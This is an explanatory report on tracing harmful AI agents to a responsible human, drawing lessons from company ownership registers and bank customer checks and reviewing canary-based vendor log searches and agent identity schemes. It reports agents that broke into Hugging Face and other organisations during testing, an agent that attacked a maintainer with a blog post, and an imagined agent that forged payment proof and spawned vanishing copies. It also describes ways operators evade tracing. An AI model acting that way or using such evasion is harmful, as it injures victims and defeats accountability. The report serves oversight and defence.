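# What company ownership registers and customer checks teach about tracing AI agents

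## What does it take to trace an AI agent to a responsible party?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as browsing websites, sending messages or making payments, with little supervision. An AI model chooses each step, and a program around the model carries it out and returns the result. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and controls its instructions and accounts. Many operators pay a model vendor, a company that runs the model on its own computers and records the calls its customers' agents make. Someone harmed by an agent has usually dealt only with the agent. To get redress, that person has to work back from what the agent did to the responsible party, the person or organisation that the law or an identity scheme makes answerable for it. A trace is the series of links from the agent's action to that party.

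Governments and banks have faced a version of this problem for decades, because a company can hold bank accounts and sign contracts while the people who run it stay hidden. They have responded with official registers of companies' owners and checks on the customers of banks and similar firms. Both have existed long enough for us to see where they work and where people evade them.

Other ways of keeping agents in check do not replace tracing them to a responsible party. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes an identity system that Chinese state bodies have built for agents, and some of the researchers work for those bodies. The researchers grant that monitoring makes behaviour visible, reputation warns the next customer and technical restrictions prevent some harm, but they argue that one can "watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have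 no defendant".

### A $40,000 fraud

We use an invented case throughout. An agent presenting itself as a retailer's purchasing assistant emails a small online camera shop and orders $40,000 worth of lenses. It sends a forged bank confirmation and gives a freight depot as the delivery address. The shop ships the lenses but is never paid. The agent ran on a vendor's model, through an account in the name of a limited company, and the agent's operator acts only through that company. The shop knows none of this and has only some emails and an unpaid invoice.

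### The four links of a trace

An investigator has to establish four things to trace the unpaid invoice to a human being, and different parties hold the evidence for them.

| Link | Evidence that can prove it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Action to agent | Messages, orders, network traffic, a digital signature on the action | The victim and the platform where the action took place |
| Agent to account or key | Logs of the agent's calls to the model; the record of who received a signing key | The model vendor or the issuer of the key |
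| Account to legal person | Customer file, identity documents, payment details | The vendor and the bank behind the payment |
| Legal person to the human in control | Ownership records, a bank's file on its customer, instructions and money flows | Government registrars, banks, lawyers, company formation agents |

The shop's records are good evidence that a fraud took place, but they don't reliably show who committed it. They may not even show that an agent wrote the emails. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents act through many of the same accounts and networks as people and leave much the same traces, and that human attackers are hard to identify for the same reason. A digital signature would help. If the agent had signed its order with a cryptographic key, the shop could show that whoever or whatever placed the order had use of that key. An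 agent credential is a signed record that ties an agent to a party and that others can check.

Even a complete log can lead investigators to the wrong agent when agents hand work to one another. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which then uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service. The log records the call and the agent that made it, but not the agent that started the task. A delegation chain is the sequence in which a user, an application and one or more agents pass along a task and its permissions. Recent work addresses how to record who had permission to act in such a chain, but according to the same paper, how to find out who actually caused a given outcome remains a largely open problem.

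The link from agent to account depends on the vendor. Chocron and colleagues assume that a vendor records the input, output, time, session identifier and customer account for each call. This record is detailed, but it covers only what passes through the vendor's own systems. In the lens fraud, the vendor has a draft of the email but cannot tell that it went to a camera shop or that the bank confirmation was false. The shop knows about the fraud but not which account was behind it. The same problem arose on a much larger scale in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own evaluation. Chocron and colleagues write that nobody knew whose agents they were until the two investigations connected.

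An account may be little more than an email address and a payment card. Someone has to connect it to a legal person, which here means a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that can own property, make contracts and be sued. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a legal registry for agents, argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. To establish those facts, an investigator needs the customer file held by the vendor or by the bank that issued the card.

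Suppose the file names the limited company. The shop can now sue the company, but the company may own nothing and the lenses are gone, so the shop needs to know who controls it. A company register can show this if it lists the true owner, as it did in a British case. The National Crime Agency was investigating a glass eel trafficker whose alleged proceeds exceeded £53 million, and connected the named recipient of a consignment to a company. According to the anti-corruption resource centre U4, information at Companies House, the UK's company registry, then showed that the trafficker owned 80% of that company, which led to a conviction.

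He and colleagues divide a trace into two parts, from action to agent and from agent to principal (the party for whom it acts). The longer division is useful because the second part can fail in three separate places. They also note that a trace can end at a definite legal person who is not the one responsible, whom they call a straw principal. In the lens case, this might be a student who was paid to open the vendor account in their own name and hand over the password, so every document in the file would be genuine.

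### Why companies pose a similar problem

Once an AI agent has been traced to a company, the remaining question is who is behind that company, as it would be for any other firm. People have long found ways to obstruct that question. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets global anti-money-laundering standards, lists the usual methods in its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* (2023). One is to use a shell company, which has no significant operations or assets. Another is to stack companies, so that each is owned by another company, preferably in another country. A third is to put someone else's name on the papers, either formally, through a hired director, or informally, through a relative.

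Layers of companies can hide an owner. RUSI's *The Role of Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Hard Power Era*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, cites an investigation into how the Chinese authority that manages the country's foreign exchange reserves bought stakes in European energy and telecoms firms. The authority used seven shell companies in the British Virgin Islands, which controlled 28 holding companies in Luxembourg, so someone who looked up the owner of a holding company would have found a shell company.

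The human at the end of such a chain is the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, regardless of whose name is on the paperwork. Laws usually define this with a numerical threshold and a catch-all for other kinds of control. The UK government's *Public register to boost company transparency* describes British rules that cover anyone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or voting rights, or who otherwise controls how it is run. Under these rules, someone who holds 30% of the company in the lens fraud is a beneficial owner, and so is someone who holds no shares but tells the director what to do. The second person is far harder to find because no share certificate records the arrangement.

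An ownership register is an official record of companies' beneficial owners. Know your customer (KYC) rules require banks and some other firms to establish who their customers are and whom those customers act for. Gatekeepers are firms that must check identity before they provide a service, including banks, lawyers, auditors, estate agents and the agencies that set up companies for clients. Each system can be used to check the other. A bank can compare what a client tells it with the register, and in the European Union, according to U4, gatekeepers must report any discrepancy they find.

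A nominee is a person or firm named as owner or director who acts for someone else. *Nominee Arrangements* (2024), from CFATF, the Caribbean branch of the FATF network, calls the person who gives the instructions the nominator and states that a nominee director is never the beneficial owner. Many nominee arrangements are lawful, but they cause trouble because identity and control have to be checked separately. An identity check confirms that a named person exists and is who they say they are, so a nominee with a valid passport passes it. Confirming that this person is really in control takes a second check.

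### How ownership registers came about

The idea of ownership registers is older than the leaked documents that popular accounts often credit with creating them, though the leaks gave registers much of their political force. FATF set its first standard on the transparency of beneficial ownership in 2003 and tightened it in 2012. Between those dates, the World Bank and the UN's drugs and crime office studied more than 150 cases of large-scale corruption and found that most involved at least one company or similar vehicle that hid the owner. In June 2013 the British government announced in *G8 2013* (2013) that companies would have to find out who owned them and that a central registry would hold this information. Later that year it decided to make the registry public. The European Union required all its member states to have registers from May 2015.

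The Panama Papers leak came after all this, so in Europe it affected who could read the registers more than whether they existed. On 3 April 2016 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published *The Panama Papers* (2016), an investigation based on leaked records of more than 214,000 offshore entities. It exposed more than 140 public officials who had used such entities to hide assets. Three months later the European Commission proposed opening the new registers to everyone and, as Tax Journal (2016) reported, cited the leak as a reason. The change became law in 2018.

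In 2021, ICIJ published another leak, the Pandora Papers, which exposed the offshore accounts of more than 30 world leaders. FATF said the revelations underscored the need for transparency about companies' true owners, in a statement quoted by Investment International. In March 2022, it changed its global standard to require countries to have an ownership register or an alternative that gives the authorities equally good access. However, FATF was already reviewing that standard, and its own inspections had given it enough reason to change it, since only 9% of countries met its test for effectively preventing the misuse of companies. FATF's *Public Statement on revisions to R.24* (2022) mentions both the inspections and "widely publicised failures".

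The movement for ownership transparency has since lost ground. The EU's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers on privacy grounds in November 2022, according to Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026). In August 2026 the United States permanently dropped the requirement for its own citizens and businesses to report ownership information, according to RUSI. Medina's *Five years after the Pandora Papers, transparency laws lose their teeth* (ICIJ, 2026) reports that the promised reforms have fallen short in New York and elsewhere.

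### Thin and thick identity

"Identifying an AI agent" can mean two quite different things. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call them thin and thick identity. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to some human principal. Thick identity tells AI agents apart from one another, as lasting units with stable and coherent goals. They want thick identity because they think the law will sometimes need to reward or penalise the agents themselves, when no human could have foreseen or prevented what an agent did. (Their remedy is an "algorithmic corporation", a company that humans own and AIs run.)

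Thin identity, the subject here, is the kind that can be compared with company law and banking. Arbel and colleagues liken it to know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and liken operators who multiply agents to owners who hide behind subsidiaries of subsidiaries. The two kinds of identity are not wholly separable, because an investigator who doesn't know which agent sent the forged confirmation may blame the operator of a different one. But for that purpose the investigator only needs to sort agents by who runs them, and doesn't have to decide whether ten copies with one operator are one agent or ten.

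Thin identity also doesn't settle who is liable. Suppose the trace in the lens fraud leads to a named woman who controls the company. She may have told the agent to defraud camera shops. She may have told it only to obtain stock as cheaply as possible, and it turned to forgery by itself. Or the agent may have followed instructions that a stranger had planted on a web page. The four links are the same in each case, but her legal position could be very different. Arbel and colleagues treat identification as a necessary first step, after which the law may or may not hold anyone liable.

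### Where the comparison is weak

AI agents differ from companies in ways that make them harder to trace. They cost almost nothing to create. Arbel and colleagues say it is "millions of times easier" to start a new copy of a model than to steal a human identity or manufacture a corporate one. That number is a figure of speech more than a measurement, but starting a copy is plainly much easier. Agents can also copy themselves, split up and disappear, whereas a dissolved company at least leaves a file behind. In a story that opens their article, a household assistant sets out to fix a slow internet connection and starts seventeen copies of itself, which bring in a crowd of cheaper agents. When federal investigators arrive three months later to ask about a break-in to a defence contractor's network, the cheaper agents no longer exist.

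The ease of creating agents may matter less than it seems, because the aim of tracing is to find operators, and operators do not multiply as their agents do. A scheme can also require some effort for each agent. In the Chinese system that He and colleagues describe, a person proves their identity once and must then deliberately link each agent to it, although sub-agents that share a parent's connection inherit the link. Services that do not require accountability may still accept unlinked agents.

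The harder difference is that an agent can exist without anyone's permission. A company exists only once a registry records it, which gives the state a natural moment to ask who owns it, but an agent exists as soon as someone runs a program. The program doesn't have to call a vendor, either. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its inner parameters, and use or modify it without the developer's oversight. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents that run entirely on the operator's own machines from their method, since there is no vendor log to search. If the lens fraud had come from such an agent, the shop would have to start from the freight depot and ask who collected the boxes.

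## Why are harmful agents hard to trace now?

An agent that runs on a vendor's model usually leaves enough evidence to identify the account behind it. But the victim holds part of that evidence and the vendor holds the rest, and neither can match the two parts. Chocron and colleagues treat this split as the core of the problem, because nothing an agent does in public points to its account with the vendor.

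The usual ways of identifying someone online don't lead to that account. The network address on the emails to the camera shop might lead to a company that rents out servers. The email account is probably disposable, and the email provider doesn't know which model wrote the messages. Analysts can sometimes tell from timing and vocabulary that an agent is at work, but any of a vendor's millions of customers might be running it. Some developers put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into the text their models generate. Chocron and colleagues point out that a watermark identifies the model and not the customer, and Bengio and colleagues warn that people can remove or forge watermarks fairly easily.

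The shop could write to every large vendor, but a vendor can search its logs only if the report contains something that also appears in them, according to Chocron and colleagues. A report that "some agent" caused harm is not enough. A court order doesn't solve this problem, because investigators must first know which vendor to approach and roughly which session (one continuous run of exchanges between an agent and its model) they want.

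### The incidents of 2026

In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, evidence of the attack and evidence of its source stayed separate for a week. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion, and its staff reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system but could not identify the model the agents used or say whether a vendor hosted it. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

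OpenAI, whose agents had done it, got in touch the next day as a worried customer. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company wanted to know whether the attack had affected its own data. On 19 July one of its monitoring tools raised an alert about odd activity in its research systems, and nobody there yet had reason to connect the two events. A day later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had kept in an account at a third company, and they contacted Hugging Face again. This time the two sets of findings matched in three places:

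- Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials while responding to the attack.
- Its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server.
- They had also come across the same account at the third company.

OpenAI said publicly on 21 July that its models were behind the breach of Hugging Face's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its police complaint.

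Few traces will be as easy as this one. OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so nobody had to look up an account or identify a customer, and it came forward once it understood what had happened. Both companies had security teams, and Hugging Face had brought in outside forensic specialists. The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI, but OpenAI made the connection itself, through an alert about something else. By then, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement, Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its own systems.

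Other victims learned what had happened from the AI's developer. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, contacted three organisations that its models had broken into during security tests. The earliest incident was in April.

An independent operator is much harder to find. In February 2026 an agent using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected it, and the agent published a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. Shambaugh described the contact in a follow-up post on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reproduces. The operator had given the agent its own accounts on a separate virtual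 machine and had switched between models from several vendors, so that "no one company had the full picture" of what it was doing. Even a vendor that searched its logs carefully would have found only part of the agent's activity.

The operator called the project a "social experiment" and, as The Decoder reports, denied ordering the post or reading it before publication. Shambaugh could not check this. He put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without instruction, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. He also found a few clues to the operator's location but did not publish them because he did not want a witch hunt. Although the case drew wide attention, the operator has not been publicly named, and Shambaugh could not be certain that an agent was responsible.

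In each of these cases, the decisive information came from the side that ran the agent. This is partly a selection effect, because when an operator stays silent, people may never realise that an agent caused the incident. The cases therefore offer little evidence that a victim can find an unwilling operator.

### Searching a vendor's logs for a planted signal

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to join the two halves without waiting for the operator. An investigator plants a distinctive signal, which they call a canary, in something the agent is about to read. If the agent passes that material to its model, the canary appears in the vendor's log alongside the customer account, and the vendor can search for it.

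Only an authority that has registered with the vendor may request a search. This could be a police force or a commercial body that acts for victims. The restriction keeps the number of requests manageable and is meant to stop people from using the method to unmask operators who have done nothing wrong. In the lens fraud, the procedure might run like this:

1. The shop reports the fraud to the police, who judge whether the operator is likely to be hiding and choose a canary to suit.
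2. Writing from the shop's email address, the police ask the agent to confirm the delivery under a reference number they have just made up. They note the time.
3. They send the number and the time to every participating vendor, because they don't know which one hosts the model.
4. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active around that time.
5. A vendor that finds the number can warn or suspend the customer itself, or it can give the police the account details if the law allows.

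A vendor has to search only the sessions that were running when the agent read the message, however many months of logs it holds.

Some agents don't accept messages, so the authority has to place canaries where it expects the agent to go next. These are planted pages or files that raise an alert when the agent opens them, and the authority uses the time of the alert in its search. An agent that harasses one person will return to the same inbox, and one that is working through a company's staff list will probably contact the next name on it. Others only favour a certain type of target, so their next step is much harder to guess.

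Under Chocron and colleagues' definition, the canary can also be text that the agent has already received, as long as no other session in the window is likely to contain it. If the fraudster's agent has stopped replying, the invoice number in one of the shop's old emails might work, provided the vendor still has the log.

The simplest canary is an exact string of characters, such as that number. It fails if the agent's software condenses or rewords incoming text before passing it on, so the researchers also tested semantic canaries, which are patterns of meaning or style. Examples include a customer who keeps asking rhetorical questions and a web page laid out like an online store. The vendor finds these with a classifier, a small model trained to recognise each pattern.

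Many innocent sessions also contain rhetorical questions, so the authority plants *k* patterns, and the vendor counts a session as a match only if it finds at least *m* of them. Suppose each pattern appears by chance in a fraction *p* of unrelated sessions, independently of the others. The chance of a false match is the sum, for every *i* from *m* to *k*, of C(*k*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*k* − *i*), where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* patterns out of *k*. With five patterns and *p* at 5%, a vendor that required only one pattern would wrongly flag about 23% of unrelated sessions, while one that required three would flag about 0.1%. However, a vendor that required three would sometimes miss the right session, because some of the planted patterns may not appear in it.

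### Detection rates and false matches

The researchers tested the method on material they had assembled themselves, without a vendor's live logs. For conversations, they had a small language model write chats and forum threads for 42 scenarios, half of them harmless, such as customer support, and half malicious, such as scams and harassment. For web browsing they took 10,000 English pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They also built 15 hacking exercises, in which an agent had to find a hidden piece of text by working through a practice website. These are the main results when the operator made no attempt to interfere:

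| Setting | What the authority planted | Marked sessions found | Unrelated sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats and forum threads | One exact string | Nearly all | Almost none |
| Chats | 20 patterns, at least 7 required | Nearly all | About 1% |
| Web pages | 5 patterns, at least 3 required | Nearly all | None in about 7,000 pages |
| Hacking exercises | 7 patterns, at least 5 required | All | About 4% |

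Exact strings do so well because there is almost no chance that an unrelated session contains the same random characters. Patterns worked less well in forum threads, which are long enough to contain many of them by accident. To keep false matches there to about 1%, the researchers had to require around 13 of 20 patterns, and they then found only about 73% of the marked threads. The result for the hacking exercises may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers acknowledge that they chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing how the alternatives performed. They also measured false matches on only 150 unmarked sessions.

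Ordinary software can unintentionally remove a canary string from a web page, because many agents strip a page down before their model reads it. The researchers tested seven common ways of doing this. Strings hidden in the page's code often disappeared, but those in the visible text nearly always survived simple clean-up. Each visible string survived more than 60% of the time even when another AI model chose what to keep. Operators can lower the detection rate by deliberately altering what their agents read, although in the tests this often made the agents worse at their tasks.

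Chocron and colleagues write of millions of sessions running at once, so even a low false-match rate would flag many innocent sessions. If a million sessions fall within the time window, a 1% rate produces 10,000 false matches alongside the true one, and a 4% rate produces 40,000. The method made no false matches in 7,000 web pages, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 0.04%, or some 400 innocent sessions in a million. The researchers propose that the vendor rank the matches by strength and have its staff review a short list. That could work if the true session stands out clearly, but the tests were far too small to show whether it would. For now, the case for the method rests mostly on exact strings.

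Search time is a smaller worry. The researchers timed searches for an exact string through sets of 2,000 to 13,000 sessions and found that search time rose in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the log as tokens, the numbered fragments into which a model divides text, was about twice as fast as searching it letter by letter, and vendors already store their logs as tokens. A large vendor would have far more sessions to search, but it could divide an exact-string search among many machines, so there is no obvious reason for it to become impractical at that scale. Semantic canaries need more preparation because the vendor has to run a classifier over every session in the window and keep the text, or the model's internal representation of it, available to the classifier.

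### What a log search depends on

The method assumes that the agent's model runs on a vendor's computers. This covers the best-known commercial models and also the open-weight models that many operators rent from hosting companies. Chocron and colleagues argue that even capable attackers accept this dependence on vendors to get better models. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who used tools from two vendors to break into several Mexican government bodies. Both examples support the assumption for now, although an attacker who used a private model would be less likely to appear among such examples. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. An operator who wants to avoid vendors therefore gives up less capability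 than the argument suggests.

The vendor must also keep its logs long enough. If a victim notices the harm only after two months, a vendor that deletes its records after 30 days will no longer have the relevant ones. Chocron and colleagues describe the log as temporary but don't say how long it should last. A longer period would help victims, but the vendor would also store more of what every other customer typed.

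The vendor also has to cooperate honestly. The researchers assume that it will search faithfully and not tip off the customer, because it would face severe legal and reputational consequences if caught cheating. That assumption is reasonable for a large company dealing with a stranger's account. It is less so when the vendor's own agents did the harm, as in July, because the company would be searching its logs for evidence against itself. A small hosting company in a country that does not enforce such requests might not answer at all.

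An authority that wants to plant a new canary must be able to reach the agent, which is easy if the agent is a chatbot that answers everyone but hard if it attacks once and then leaves. The researchers say that they did not fully test canaries left in an agent's expected path. They also did not test campaigns that an operator spreads across several agents or vendors, where someone would have to combine the results of many searches. The agent that attacked Shambaugh would have raised this second problem.

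Even a perfect search leads only to an account. The account might belong to a platform that builds agents for its own customers on the vendor's model, and the authority would have to ask the platform the same question. It might also be in a false or borrowed name. In the lens fraud, the vendor would give the police a file on the limited company, or on the student who sold a password, and the rest of the trace would still be missing.

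### Is ordinary investigation enough?

Chocron and colleagues argue that the existing ways of getting redress all fail because none of them links the harm to a session at the vendor. In the July incident, two companies found such a link within hours by comparing notes, but only because the same credentials, server name and third-party account happened to appear in both companies' records. The incident therefore does not show that existing methods are enough. Faster analysis would not have supplied the link without those matches. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the attack log and estimates that they did in hours what would normally take days, but it still could not name the model when it published its findings.

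It also helped that the operator was a large company that was investigating its own systems and willing to talk. Shambaugh had to wait until the anonymous operator in his case chose to come forward, and then he could not verify that person's story.

A log search would remove the need for a lucky clue, because the authority creates the clue itself. But an authority would still have to take up each report, write the message to the agent and approach the vendors. The researchers restrict requests to registered authorities, partly so that vendors are not overwhelmed. The police would probably do all this for an attack on a major AI platform, but they may not do it for a shop that has lost $40,000 worth of lenses. The shop would also need the agent to still be answering its email. The agent carried no signed credential that the shop could have checked before shipping.

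## What do current agent identity schemes prove?

Several schemes would let an agent identify itself before anyone deals with it, and nearly all of them rely on digital signatures. An operator generates two matching numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. Software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this message, but not who that was, because anyone can generate a pair of keys without giving a name.

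A credential can supply the name. It is a statement about whoever holds a particular key, such as "this key belongs to an agent run by the following company". An issuer signs the statement with its own key. To rely on a credential, the camera shop would have to check the issuer's signature, confirm that the credential is still valid, and ask the agent to sign something new to show that it has the matching private key. The shop would then know what the issuer had stated, but how far it could trust the statement would depend on what the issuer had done to verify it.

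### A signed request, step by step

Suppose the agent in the lens fraud had ordered through the shop's website instead of by email. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe a protocol, generally known as Web Bot Auth, that lets automated software sign its requests to websites. It would work roughly like this:

1. The operator generates a key pair and gives the private key to the software that runs the agent.
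2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, which is a small file at a standard location on its own web domain.
3. When the agent places the order, its software chooses which parts of the request to cover and signs them.
4. The software adds three lines to the request. One lists the parts that the signature covers, one carries the signature itself, and one tells the shop where to find the directory.
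5. The shop's server fetches the public key and checks the signature.

If the check succeeds, the shop knows that the request came from someone who holds a key listed at that domain. How useful this is as evidence depends partly on the third step. TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, points out in its newsletter that the sender decides what to sign. A signature that covers only the shop's address and the time would prove that the agent visited, but not that it ordered $40,000 worth of lenses. The underlying standard also lets the sender sign a digest, which is a short fingerprint of the order's contents. A shop that wants proof of the order should require one. It should also keep a copy of the public key, since the operator can later delete the directory.

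The directory also has a weakness, which Jonathan Hoyland raised at a November 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. He warned that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own address, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). A fraudster who copies a key can't sign with it, but could make another firm's traffic appear to come from the fraudster's domain. A listing is therefore better evidence if the key's holder has also signed a statement naming the domain.

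Even with a valid signature, the shop can trace an agent only to a domain name, which costs a few dollars. Domain sellers usually check little more than whether the buyer's email address or phone number works. A companion proposal, the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would add a card on which an agent's operator states its identity, purpose and expected request rate. Because the operator writes the card, a fraudulent operator could claim to be a retailer.

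The signature is much more useful if the domain belongs to a large vendor. If a vendor's own agent service signed the request, the victim knows which vendor to ask, and the time and contents of the order should be enough to find the session. *Web Bot Auth*, an explainer on a personal website, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the web infrastructure company Cloudflare already use signed requests in production. However, an operator who writes their own agent program and only rents the model would not get the vendor's signature.

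### Identifying the session

An agent could also carry an ID that leads directly to the right session. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed this before most current schemes existed. It attaches an ID to each instance of an AI system, which for most purposes means one user's continuous chat session. The ID combines an identifier, made up of a system code and an instance code, with attributes such as safety documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

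Chan and colleagues illustrate these links with a telephone scam. A user tells an agent to make fraudulent calls, and the agent creates several sub-agents through different companies. Each sub-agent has to show its ID to the telephone service, which stores it with the call record. When victims complain, the police take the IDs to the companies that ran the sub-agents and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. They concede that the police could perhaps identify both by tracing network addresses, so in this case the IDs might only save time. IDs would have helped more in the lens fraud, because an ID on the order would have removed the need to plant a signal and hope that the agent read it.

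According to Chan and colleagues, a recipient can trust an ID only if it arrives unaltered, comes from its claimed author and belongs to the instance that presents it, and if the recipient trusts the author. They show how existing technology could deal with tampering, forgery and the use of one instance's ID by another. They leave aside whom to trust and whether the information in the ID is accurate, so an ID can pass every technical test and still contain a mistake or a lie.

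The identifier doesn't name the user. The deployer, the company that runs the system for its users, may keep a database that connects the identifier to an account, and an investigator would have to ask for the entry. Users can avoid having instances linked by copying text from an old session into a new one, and they can lend an ID to someone else. Chan and colleagues leave open how to give IDs to agents that people run on their own machines. They suggest an automated service like the one that issues free security certificates to websites, but those certificates confirm only that the applicant controls the web address.

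### Proving the user's permission

A shop may also want to know whether anyone authorised the agent to buy lenses. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends two protocols that many websites already use. OAuth lets a user give one service access to their data on another, so a calendar app can, for example, read flight bookings from an airline. OpenID Connect adds information about who the user is, and many sites use it to let people log in with an existing account from another service.

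In South and colleagues' design, the user logs in with an identity provider and registers the agent there. Three digital records, called tokens, then describe the arrangement:

- The user's ID token contains information about the person, as it does in an ordinary login.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

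An honest retailer could use this to limit its purchasing agent to $5,000 per order, and the shop would reject an order for $40,000. South and colleagues recommend building such limits around specific resources, such as accounts, folders or websites, because ordinary software can enforce them. They consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to serve as the only safeguard.

The limits protect honest users from their own agents, and shops from orders that nobody authorised. They don't stop a fraudster, who can sign a delegation for any amount. The delegation token would still help an investigator by pointing to the user's login, but South and colleagues allow that login to be as little as an email account, though they mention stronger digital identities as an alternative. The signatures are valid with either, so a shop that checks only the signatures may not notice which one the user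 has.

Many agents don't yet identify themselves separately from their users. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that impersonate their users, for instance by operating a web browser as the user would, so that only the user is visible to the service. The paper recommends an "on-behalf-of" token that names both the user and the agent. This gives investigators a clear record of the first handover, from user to agent.

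Later handovers are harder to record. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, says OAuth assumes that a person is present to give consent and that access passes in a single step from one application to one service. But an agent may work overnight and pass parts of the job to other agents. Developers who apply OAuth unchanged often let the agent reuse the user's own token or give it a key with very broad powers, and both make it harder to tell who did what. One newer protocol helps with consent by letting a user approve on one device a request made on another. But the survey found no widely deployed token that carries a delegation chain others can verify cryptographically.

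The problem gets worse when a task passes between organisations. Suppose a retailer allows its agent to spend $5,000, and that agent allows a freight company's agent to spend $500. The camera shop should be able to check that the second agent has no more authority than the first gave it. The IETF's *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft from August, notes that often only the issuer's own policy enforces this limit, so an outsider has to trust the issuer. The shop may have no agreement with that issuer and no particular reason to trust it.

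### Payment networks, blockchains and company codes

Payment companies have adapted the phrase "know your customer" into "know your agent". Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in 2025, uses signed web requests, but merchants look up the key in a directory that Visa controls, and an operator can't list its key there unless Visa approves the agent. Mastercard's Agent Pay, from the same year, registers agents and issues payment tokens, which stand in for a card number and work only within the permission the cardholder gave. Both schemes link the purchase to a card, and a bank has a file on the cardholder. Among the schemes that businesses can already use, these probably offer the best route from an agent to a legal person. They cover only card payments, though, so they wouldn't have helped trace the lens fraudster, who never paid.

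ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for agents on Ethereum, a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers maintain together). It gives each agent a numbered entry that links to a description of the agent and ways to contact it. Separate registries hold customer feedback and the results of checks on the agent's work. Anyone can verify which blockchain address controls an entry, and nobody can rewrite the entry's history unnoticed. But people can create addresses without identifying themselves, so the registry may show that an agent has a good record without showing who runs it. If the operator converts the agent's earnings into ordinary money through an exchange, the exchange may have checked their identity, and an investigator could try to get that information.

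The Legal Entity Identifier is a 20-character code that identifies a company or other organisation rather than an agent. Regulators introduced it after the 2008 financial crisis so that they could tell who had traded with whom. Before assigning a code, an issuer checks the organisation's details, normally against an official business register. A newer digital version, the vLEI, lets a company prove its identity with a signature and issue credentials to named officers. A company could also issue credentials to its agents, and a shop could then verify that an order came from an agent of that company. The system also collects data on the parent companies that include the firm in their consolidated accounts, but it does not record the human beneficial owners.

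| Design | What it can prove | What it takes on trust | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web requests | The request came from the holder of a key listed at a domain | Who is behind the domain | IETF draft, already in use |
| Instance IDs (Chan and colleagues) | Which session acted, and through the deployer's records, which account | Whether the ID's contents are accurate and whose account it is | Research proposal |
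| Delegated credentials (South and colleagues) | Which login authorised the agent, and to do what | Who is behind the login | Research proposal based on deployed protocols |
| Card networks' schemes | The network approved the agent, and a card account is behind the payment | Whether the cardholder runs the agent | Commercial rollout |
| ERC-8004 | Which blockchain address controls the agent's entry | Who controls the address | Draft standard with working registries |
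| vLEI | The key belongs to a particular company or its officer | Who owns and controls the company | In use for companies, new for agents |

These designs are best at linking an action to a key. The link from a key to an account is as reliable as the issuer's records, which are probably very good for a large vendor or bank. The link from an account to a legal person is reliable only where someone has checked documents, as banks and issuers of Legal Entity Identifiers do. None of the six designs establishes which human is in control.

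In the lens fraud, current identity schemes would lead to the student who sold a password. An instance ID would lead to the student's account, a delegation token would carry the student's login, and a card payment would lead to the student's bank. These records would all be correct, but none would identify the person who ran the agent. China's national system for agents starts from a person's verified identity, which makes false names harder to use, but a willing student could pass that check too.

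### Standards work in late 2026

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, so a draft's existence is little evidence of support for it. A working group may adopt a draft and revise it, and it becomes a published standard only after further review. Web Bot Auth has reached the adoption stage. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, the working group started in October 2025 and was due to submit its authentication specifications for review by the end of April 2026. Meunier and Major's draft became a working group document only on 1 September, according to the IETF's record of its history.

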